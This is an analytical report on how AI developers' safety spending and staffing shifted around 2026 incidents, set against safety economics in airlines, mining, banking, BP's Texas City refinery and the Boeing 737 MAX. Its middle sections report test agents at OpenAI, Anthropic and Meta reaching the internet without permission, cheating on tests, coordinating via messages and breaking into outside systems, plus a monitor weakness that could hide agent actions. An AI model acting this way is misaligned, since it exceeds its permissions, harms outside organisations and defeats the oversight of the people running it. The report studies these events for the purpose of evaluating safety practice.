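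Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Most of that cost was lost economic activity, which suggests that his totals would include slower AI development as well as research spending.

Complete protection would be worth 5 percent of GDP, but this calculation doesn't estimate how much protection the money would buy either. It also assumes a 1 percent risk, which some researchers consider much too high and others much too low.

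Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or about $300 billion, on safety is worthwhile in most cases. If Anthropic put its entire compute spending of nearly $40 billion a year into safety, which would put it out of business, it would supply about 13 percent of that amount. His estimate is therefore better evidence that society spends too little on safety than that any particular company spends the wrong share.

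### Judging adequacy from a share

A safety share is an average, but whether a developer spends enough on safety depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent. A developer with a share of 6 percent could be spending enough if its researchers had no promising use for more money, while one with a share of 30 percent could be spending too little if its researchers had such a use.

Requests for compute give more direct evidence of whether a developer meets the benchmark. Most large research organisations keep a queue of proposed experiments, and managers decide which ones get chips. If good safety experiments wait for months while less valuable capability experiments run, the next unit of compute would do more good in safety. An outside evaluator with access to the queue could look for this pattern. For the same reason, *Fortune*'s account of refused requests at OpenAI would be informative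 even if the company had never promised the 20 percent.

A constant safety share can also become inadequate as development speeds up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR used internal data and interviews with staff, though Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. At twice the speed, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability, so they need to do twice as much each month to be equally ready. AI agents may help them do so, but the safety share does not measure how much they help.

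Measuring safety spending as a share of compute misses some expensive precautions. In an exchange with the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Dario Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests aggressively enough to inconvenience legitimate users. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive for Anthropic, but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled it to act. Calvin's own list included $500 billion of compute deals and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Delaying a major model may have cost Anthropic more than it spends on safety research in a year.

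Anthropic adds that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down, though it does not predict by how much. If coordination would change how Anthropic divides its compute, the present division reflects what its rivals are doing as well as how dangerous the company thinks its models are.

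## How staff and compute moved around the incidents of 2026

The dates of many incidents and decisions from the summer of 2026 are public, so they can help show how developers respond when a danger becomes more urgent. A safety share from a single week cannot show this. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. By the end of August, both companies had stopped some of their training and moved engineers to security work.

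A company increases its investment in safety when it moves an engineer from product work to security, even if it hires nobody, but not when it moves a researcher between safety teams. OpenAI made both kinds of move in 2026.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI had been rearranging its safety staff for two years before the break-in. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 and later the AGI Readiness team. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission to staff and the public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), it recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic the same month to run its Preparedness team, which judged whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

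A larger change came in July. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described a memo telling staff that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would now report to a vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The merger was not a response to the break-in, because news of the memo appeared on 10 July, nine days before a security alert led OpenAI to discover what its agents were doing. It also did not cause the agents' unauthorised internet access, which had begun in May.

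The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, so the dispute is mainly about whether a single team still exists.

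Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* calls the changes staff cuts, but The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. If that is right, OpenAI moved its safety capacity without reducing it. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, a narrower subject than his previous one.

There is a reasonable case for spreading safety staff across teams. Colleagues can send warnings to a central team and then forget them, and its members may not work closely with the people who build the models. Specialists who work alongside those people can influence a design before it is finished. Critics answer that nobody then sees all the risks together, and that the people judging a model work beside those who want to release it. Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment, told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI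 was ignoring safety in favour of products. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window* that departures from OpenAI were not "atypical" and only attracted more attention than those from other companies.

The break-in does not show whether a central team works better than specialists spread across other teams. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed some of the agents' activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand its significance. The Preparedness team still existed at the time, so having a central team was not enough to get the warning to the right people. Dispersed specialists might have done better, or they might have seen only their own part of the problem.

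### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates needed to judge the timing of the company's response. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents on a server that stored software packages. On 26 May another agent used the same server to reach the internet. By 4 July the agents were so active that the server failed. Security staff repaired it and cyberattack tests resumed, but by 8 July the agents were online again. They broke into Hugging Face over the following days. The alert that exposed them came on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access.

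OpenAI had recognised the underlying hazard much earlier. The agents were looking for answers to their tests, and developers have known for at least a decade that AI systems may cheat to earn a reward. OpenAI had also spent money on the problem. It was already using chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, on many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But it did not run these monitors on the tests that led to the break-in.

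OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had studied the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the agents after the observations in May.

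OpenAI already had another safeguard in the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT. When it later ran the tests with these in place, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The company had tested its models with weaker safeguards partly to find out what they could do, so it needed stronger isolation around those tests more than a new technique. Its safety spending began before the harm but did not protect the test environment where the harm started.

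### Pausing the training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold. According to its *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August. If the hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, it lasted 39 days.

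The two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said the new controls had come at "great cost" but gave no total. Outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. By August, OpenAI's revenue had passed a rate of $40 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $15 million in less than four hours, so the delay mattered more than the computing cost.

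Smaller training runs and product work continued during the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then assessed these tasks one by one, and many were still on hold in mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development.

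OpenAI's pause may not have been a sign of serious alarm about a later catastrophe. The company delayed only some of its work, and a developer that has lost control of its test systems may have to stop using them during repairs, whatever it believes about later risks. The pause would suggest serious alarm under Gan's race model, in which a developer acting alone would accept a two-week delay only if the delay reduced cumulative hazard by about 4 percentage points.

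OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, because it was developing Astra, a model whose cyberattack capabilities might reach the level its Preparedness Framework calls critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI first published the framework in 2023. It says Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. This is the best evidence in the company's favour on timing, because it had named the danger years earlier, written down a response, and acted before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. It is weaker evidence that developers act without a warning, since another OpenAI model had demonstrated the danger a few weeks before.

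OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

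The second pause is evidence that OpenAI's response to safety problems lasted. OpenAI had now stopped its most commercially important work twice within three months, the second time without a major break-in. But the error showed that the new controls were incomplete. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

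### A quarter of the production engineers

The largest reported movement of staff at OpenAI was from production engineering to security. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The figure comes from one unnamed person. OpenAI has not confirmed it, but said in August that it "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment". Heath (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had shifted resources toward safety.

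The same story is much less favourable on timing. Five people familiar with OpenAI said that some employees had raised concerns about its security before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details of its GPT-4 model. The reported transfer came almost three years later.

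Three of the sources also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, the isolated environments where researchers test new models. The agents exploited weaknesses in these tools. Some employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, as the race models would predict.

OpenAI disputes that it neglected security. It says it invests heavily in security, has had a strong approach under a chief information security officer who joined in October 2024, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It may also have hired many security staff before August without announcing it. But a company that had already spent enough would not usually need to move a quarter of its production engineers within weeks of a break-in.

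How much the transfer adds depends on how long it lasts. If 100 engineers move to security for a year, security gains 100 engineer-years of work, but if they return to their old jobs after three months, it gains only 25. OpenAI still showed some interest in security in a statement of 3 November, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). It announced another "internal security sprint" and more than quadrupled its rewards to outsiders who report critical flaws. However, "sprint" suggests a short burst of work, and the announcement came after Reuters had asked the company about its employees' warnings.

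### Three dismissals

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), the three had been instrumental in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the agents' behaviour. He said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

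OpenAI said the researchers had violated policies on handling sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said it was still investing significant resources in monitoring research and was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not publish the evidence against the three, so outsiders cannot tell which account is correct.

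The direct loss was three people, a small number compared with the engineers reportedly transferred, but the indirect loss could be larger. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely. The warning in May did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. If employees become less willing to pass on such warnings, a bigger security budget may not make up for it.

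### Anthropic's engineers and its delayed model

Anthropic looked for incidents of its own after OpenAI's. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* says Anthropic's review found three Claude models that had hacked real organisations during tests run by outside groups. By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, the number had risen to four. According to The Indian Express (2026), the filing says the test environment allowed internet access despite instructions forbidding it, and the models spent about 10 to 34 hours on these exercises. Anthropic blamed the configuration and found no evidence that its models had deliberately evaded oversight or coordinated with one another.

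The company had recognised the general hazard before these discoveries, since its Frontier Safety Roadmap already included plans to search for suspicious behaviour by AI systems. But it found the break-ins only after a competitor's accident prompted it to check, so this part of its safety investment came late.

On 19 August Axios reported that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted some cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic thought it should test its models in safer environments but did not need to stop training altogether. Still, its response was closer to OpenAI's than its earlier comment suggested.

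Anthropic also said on 31 August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is nearly five times the 32 safety openings that Axios counted in July, so an outsider who followed only the company's adverts would have missed most of the change. Paying 150 people $285,000 each, the top salary in the July adverts for analysts, would cost about $43 million a year. But some of the 150 may not be working on safety, because reliability work can mean keeping a service from crashing, which helps customers but does little to stop a model from attacking someone.

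The strongest case of early action involved a different risk. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. The company had named this risk in its security goals, and published accounts of the delay mention no theft that prompted it. There had been warnings elsewhere, though. In January, a jury had convicted a former Google employee of stealing confidential AI information on behalf of China.

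Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, each month of delay cost about $270 million, six times the annual salaries of the transferred engineers. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic took theft seriously. But a thief would take the company's most valuable property, so Anthropic had a stronger commercial reason to prevent theft than to prevent harms that fall mostly on outsiders. The work to prevent theft was still unfinished in late October, when a security start-up said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached channels where employees discussed sensitive details of its models.

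Misuse by paying customers is a harder test of persistence, because Anthropic continues to earn money from suspected violators while it investigates them, so faster enforcement reduces its income. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Applied to the $16.3 billion it earned in the first half of the year, that range is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Many of these customers may have broken commercial rules without endangering anyone. Anthropic expects violators' share of revenue to fall as enforcement improves. If it does, that will be better evidence of persistence than an increase in the number of analysts.

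### Google and Meta

Google moved its staff in the opposite direction from OpenAI. It transferred a 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, as the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports. Critics feared that the team would lose access to DeepMind's work and become less independent and less able to detect threats.

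If all 90 people kept their jobs, capacity moved but stayed the same size. The argument for OpenAI's arrangement is that safety staff work best beside the people building the models, which counts against Google's arrangement. A defender of Google could say that staff outside the laboratory depend less on the managers whose models they assess. This independence would help only if DeepMind let them see the models and global affairs, which has its own interest in the company's reputation, left them free to report bad news.

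The Decoder reports that Meta also had an incident, in which its Spark model exploited security flaws in a connected service after a configuration error. Meta had recognised the hazard by the time it reported the incident, but the incident does not show whether Meta then moved staff or compute to address it. If xAI published dated figures for its safety staff, researchers could check whether its staffing changed after it recognised a risk.

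### Why the sequence does not prove the cause

The table classifies the main changes of 2026. "Grew" includes delay that a company accepted and staff it brought in from other work.

| Date | Change | Had the firm named the risk earlier? | Did harm come first? | Safety capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment | No single risk involved | No known trigger | Unclear |
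| July | OpenAI put safety teams under research | Yes | Not that OpenAI knew of | Moved |
| End of July | OpenAI divided Preparedness work by subject | Yes | Yes | Moved, on most accounts |
| July and August | OpenAI paused some training | Yes | Yes, though not from Astra | Grew |
| August | OpenAI moved production engineers to security | Yes | Yes | Grew |
| By 31 August | Anthropic halted some tests and training | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Grew temporarily |
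| By 31 August | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers | Yes | Yes | Grew, but perhaps by fewer than 150 |
| September | OpenAI paused training again | Yes | Limited unauthorised access | Grew temporarily |
| Early October | OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers | Yes | Yes | Shrank by three |
| By October | Anthropic delayed training a new model | Yes | No known theft as trigger | Grew |
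| 2026 | Google moved its responsibility team | Unclear | No known trigger | Moved |

Most of the increases in staff and compute came after harm had occurred, while several of the reorganisations were unrelated to it. The timing alone does not show that incidents cause developers to invest, because the companies might have made some of the same changes anyway. However, one unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) credits the Hugging Face attack with a broader change in how AI companies think about developing larger models safely.

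OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had added urgency. Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. Both statements may be true, since either Astra or the Hugging Face attack alone might have led to tighter security in August.

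The transfer of production engineers has another possible cause. In July three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some of OpenAI's internal systems. That attack would have been a good reason to reassign engineers even if no AI agent had escaped. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI faced questions from the White House and other officials. Scrutiny from investors or officials could have led the companies to spend more.

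A comparison group, like the unbreached firms in the study of data breaches, would help to separate these causes. Suppose OpenAI's safety share rose from 6 to 10 percent between June and September, while a similar developer without an incident went from 6 to 9 percent. If the two companies would otherwise have followed the same trend, the incident would account for about 1 percentage point of OpenAI's 4-point rise.

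That last condition is impossible to check with only one company on each side. A single unrelated decision at either company, such as starting a large training run, could produce the whole difference. There may also be no unaffected developer to compare with, since OpenAI's accident led Anthropic to review its own tests. In the example, if the second developer had raised its share by 3 points because OpenAI's accident alarmed it, the true effect on OpenAI would be close to 4 points and the comparison would miss most of it.

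The public record also covers some kinds of change better than others. Companies tend to announce pauses and extra engineers, while news of disbanded teams usually comes from departing staff or journalists. A developer that steadily raised its safety spending and had no accidents might hardly appear in the record, though it would be the best example of a company investing in response to a risk before harm occurs.

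The content of the companies' changes is better evidence of cause than their timing. OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory on the kind of test where it had been absent. After a warning had led to no action, it set clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run. Staff are now expected to pause an activity within 30 minutes of the most severe alerts unless they can show that the alert is false. OpenAI also began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, because agents stuck on such tasks had driven much of the attack. Astra's capabilities explain why OpenAI wanted stronger security in general, but not why it chose these particular changes. The break-in very probably influenced what OpenAI spent money on, though its effect on total spending is unknown.

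## Whether other industries spent when they knew of a hazard

The incidents of 2026 involved a handful of AI developers over a few months. Airlines, manufacturers, banks and oil companies have faced known hazards for decades, so economists can compare many firms. After some accidents, official investigators have also read a firm's internal records and compared what its managers knew with what they spent.

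Most of these firms had to follow safety regulations, so not all of their safety spending was voluntary. But they still had a good deal of choice, because rules set only a minimum and firms sometimes fall short of it when they expect no inspection.

### When money is short

An airline always knows that its aircraft can crash. If safety depended only on what the airline knew, a bad year for profits would make no difference to its accident rate. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She measured profitability by the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses, and compared it with accidents in the following year. In her model, an airline's expected number of accidents is

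departures × e^(β·margin + other factors)

The other factors include the airline's average flight length, its experience, and conditions that affected every airline in a given year. Rose estimated β at −0.97, so an increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin, one standard deviation in her sample, is associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

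Good management might explain both an airline's profits and its safety. To check, Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, and the estimated effect of profits on accidents became larger and more precise. But she could not observe safety spending, so she inferred it from accidents. The effect also came mainly from the smaller airlines. Among the six largest, profits had no clear connection with accidents, perhaps because large firms can borrow more easily or because the regulator watches them more closely.

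BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's later analysis of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than their profit goal. Each 10 percent deviation from the goal went with a 7 percent fall in the likelihood of an accident. Managers who can just reach a target may be more tempted to save on training or maintenance than those who have no hope of reaching it.

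In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied more common harms, such as falls, strains and cuts. They matched official injury records from about 25,000 US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, the injury rate at its workplaces the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. Earlier injuries were not linked to later debt, so the injuries probably did not cause the borrowing.

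Companies with more debt may differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others'. In 2004, the United States briefly cut its tax on profits that companies brought home from abroad. In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due. During the 2000s, rising oil prices enriched companies that owned oil wells alongside other businesses. Cohn and Wardlaw used the difference-in-differences method described earlier for data breaches, and estimated that extra cash flow worth about 15 percent of a company's assets would lower its injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 percent.

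Each comparison has weaknesses. Injury rates in the two groups of companies were already moving differently before the credit crisis, and the oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces at 19 firms. However, a hidden cause could explain the results only if it produced the same pattern in three unrelated events. Safety spending is hard to observe in other industries, as it is at AI developers. Cohn and Wardlaw could not observe it because companies do not generally track it.

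Other research mostly agrees. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become more dangerous after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders press it to cut costs. But an earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small, and that a firm can cut safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

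These firms were neglecting a danger that also cost them money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that an injury costs the employer about $99,000, partly because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, though they warn readers to treat the figure with caution. The spending model introduced earlier can explain the neglect with one change. Let λ be what the firm gives up for each dollar it spends on safety. The firm's best amount is then

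s = ln(k·p·H/λ)/k

So far λ has been 1, or less when safety work brought in revenue. A firm that is short of cash may value a dollar in hand at $2 (λ = 2) because it needs the money to pay its lenders. With the same hypothetical numbers (k = 2, p = 2 percent, H = 100 billion dollars), its spending falls from 0.69 billion to 0.35 billion dollars and the remaining chance of harm doubles from 0.5 to 1 percent, even though the firm has learned nothing new about the danger.

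### When business is good

The effect of extra money on a firm's safety can depend on where the money comes from. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied US metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially. But when a mine received more cash without any rise in the value of its output, injuries fell.

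A higher metal price makes an hour of mining more valuable. If an inspection stops a mine for an hour and costs it $10,000 worth of ore, a 50% rise in the metal price raises that cost to $15,000, although the mine can now afford it more easily. In the model, the extra cash lowers λ and the higher cost of stopping raises it. Charles and colleagues found that the cost of stopping generally mattered more.

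This also explains why Cohn and Wardlaw got the opposite result from rising oil prices. They left out the oil-producing sites and looked only at the companies' other workplaces, which benefited from the cash but had no reason to hurry.

Frontier developers in 2026 are more like the mines than the struggling airlines. Their revenue is growing quickly, so they can easily pay for more safety analysts, but each month of delay costs them more than it would have a year earlier. If they behave as the mines did, growth will make them more willing to hire and less willing to delay.

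### The standing of risk managers

A firm can employ people to warn it of danger and then ignore them, so economists have also studied how much influence these people have. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). They hand-collected data on how each company organised its risk management and combined it into an index of how strong and independent the risk managers were.

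Companies that scored highly in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer privately issued mortgage-backed securities, many of which later lost much of their value, and traded less in off-balance-sheet derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the high-scoring companies faced less risk of large losses in 2007 and 2008. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, as published in 2013, also reports that they had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a high score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses afterwards.

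The main doubt is whether the risk managers caused this caution. A cautious board may appoint strong risk managers and also avoid risky mortgages, without the first causing the second. Ellul and Yerramilli still found the link after allowing for lasting differences between banks and for the possibility that past risk had shaped the controls. But a bank whose attitude to risk changed could have changed its controls and its risk-taking at the same time.

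If banks set up strong risk oversight because they were already cautious, another bank could copy their organisation and gain nothing. After the 2008 financial crisis, US law required large banks to appoint a chief risk officer who reported directly to the chief executive and to a risk committee of the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* notes that banks might comply while treating the requirement as a nuisance. An AI developer could likewise give its safety staff impressive titles while other people make the decisions.

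Banks also had strong reasons to avoid these losses, which fell first on their own shareholders. The differences between banks suggest that a firm may underestimate a danger to itself if the people who understand that danger lack influence.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarted a processing tower at BP's refinery in Texas City after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without draining any, while faulty instruments hid the rising level. Liquid then burst from a vent stack of 1950s design, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 other people.

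The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) uses 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents to show what managers knew about the refinery's condition and what happened to its budget.

| Year | What managers knew or heard | What happened to spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | One BP refinery head thought the planned cuts were unsafe | BP told refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent, and Texas City cut them by about 23 percent |
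| 2001 | Texas City managers warned that a worker would die within three to four years unless safety improved significantly | Spending rose, mainly on unplanned repairs and on energy and environmental projects |
| 2002 | A study warned of a possible major accident and recommended $235 million more for maintenance | BP's refining leaders in London told refinery heads to curb spending |
| 2003 | An audit found the equipment in poor condition and budgets too small for known risks | Managers proposed $150 million of repairs over five years, while another project sought more than $30 million in capital cuts |
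| 2004 | Three major accidents killed three people | Managers adopted a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25 percent |
| Early 2005 | Consultants reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe at the site | BP sought another 25 percent budget cut |

BP had recognised the risk for years before the explosion but did not spend in time to address it. The problem began under the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, which merged with BP. Maintenance spending fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, and BP's analysts concluded in 2002 that this had caused the refinery's poor condition.

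The maintenance budget at BP's refinery rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, so an outsider who saw only the budget could have missed the neglect. BP also found that the refinery was spending more than others of similar size and complexity. Managers treated the difference as waste to eliminate, although a plant in worse repair needs more maintenance. Comparing the shares that two AI developers devote to safety could mislead in the same way if one developer's models are more dangerous than the other's.

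BP did spend on safety, but much of the money went to preventing injuries such as falls and burns. In 2004 it expanded a programme in which staff watched one another for unsafe behaviour, and they reported 48,000 observations that year. The refinery announced its best injury rate ever. But these efforts do little to stop a tower from overflowing. Between 2002 and 2004, the yearly number of leaks and spills from equipment rose from 399 to 607.

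Managers' pay may have contributed to this. Until 2003, bonuses at Texas City depended partly on how promptly managers completed work to prevent fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP then dropped that measure, and the completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The refinery's manager for this work blamed the decline on the change in bonuses.

BP would have gained by preventing the explosion, which caused financial losses of more than $1.5 billion. Spending the $235 million recommended in 2002 would have paid for itself if it had lowered the chance of such a loss by 16 percentage points, even without counting the deaths. That spending might not have prevented this explosion, because most of the money was for docks, storage tanks and utilities. But managers knew before the restart that a level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve on the tower were not working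 properly. Repairing them would have cost very little by comparison.

The managers who made the cuts did not bear BP's losses. They had to meet that year's budget, whereas an explosion might never happen or might happen under their successors. Less of the bad news also reached senior executives. A report to BP's chief executive on refining in 2004 described real progress on safety without mentioning the three deaths at Texas City. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined safety at BP's US refineries and found "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategy. The banks' risk index was meant to measure this weakness.

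BP had already had three serious incidents, including a fire, at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. It found that managers there had put short-term savings ahead of safety, and its chief executive promised that the company would learn from the incidents. Yet the Board found that several managers, including executives, knew little about the lessons. A developer's response to one incident is therefore weak evidence that it will prevent another elsewhere in the company.

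BP agreed that it could have prevented the explosion. But after the Board's chair blamed worldwide budget cuts, a BP spokesman said the company did not understand the basis for some of the Board's comments, Oil & Gas Journal reported in *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. The Board's wider conclusion does not depend on who was right, because BP's own studies had linked the cuts to the refinery's decline.

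The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called for rules requiring oil and chemical companies to assess how mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts would affect safety. Under such rules, BP would have had to compare the savings with the danger before making the cuts. The industry has been slow to learn from the Texas City explosion. The Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects it with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

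### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the aircraft in September 2020.

The committee found that Boeing had evidence of the danger in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator after the software activated by mistake. He judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still kept the single-sensor design, and assumed that airline pilots would react much faster.

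Boeing was hurrying to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training existing 737 pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training became necessary. Drawing attention to MCAS would have made that training more likely. These commercial pressures discouraged Boeing from treating a test result as a serious warning and from paying for a remedy.

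The committee also reported that Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged Boeing in June 2018 to pause production because staff were exhausted and under too much pressure. His warning is evidence of how Boeing treated concerns about its schedule, but accident investigators did not blame the crashes on factory conditions.

Boeing's customers were at risk and could buy from Airbus, which should have given the company a strong incentive to spend on safety. The United States grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, at great cost to Boeing. But a firm acts on the loss it expects, and Boeing's managers seem to have thought a crash very unlikely. An AI developer could make a similar misjudgement if it finds a dangerous behaviour in one test and assumes users or monitors will catch it.

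### Platforms built for rising seas

Oil companies' response to climate change tests more directly whether firms spend to protect themselves while neglecting harm to others. In 2015 Amy Lieberman and Susanne Rust reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that companies had designed their own installations for rising seas while opposing action on climate change. In 1989 Shell raised the planned height of a $3 billion gas platform in the North Sea by a metre or two. In the 1990s, designers of a project off Nova Scotia, whose owners included Mobil and Shell, allowed for the sea to rise half a metre.

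During the same period, several large oil companies belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that publicly disputed the science and lobbied against limits on emissions. The companies' engineers considered the hazard real enough to spend money on when it threatened company property, but the companies made no comparable effort to prevent damage to other people's coasts, which was an external cost.

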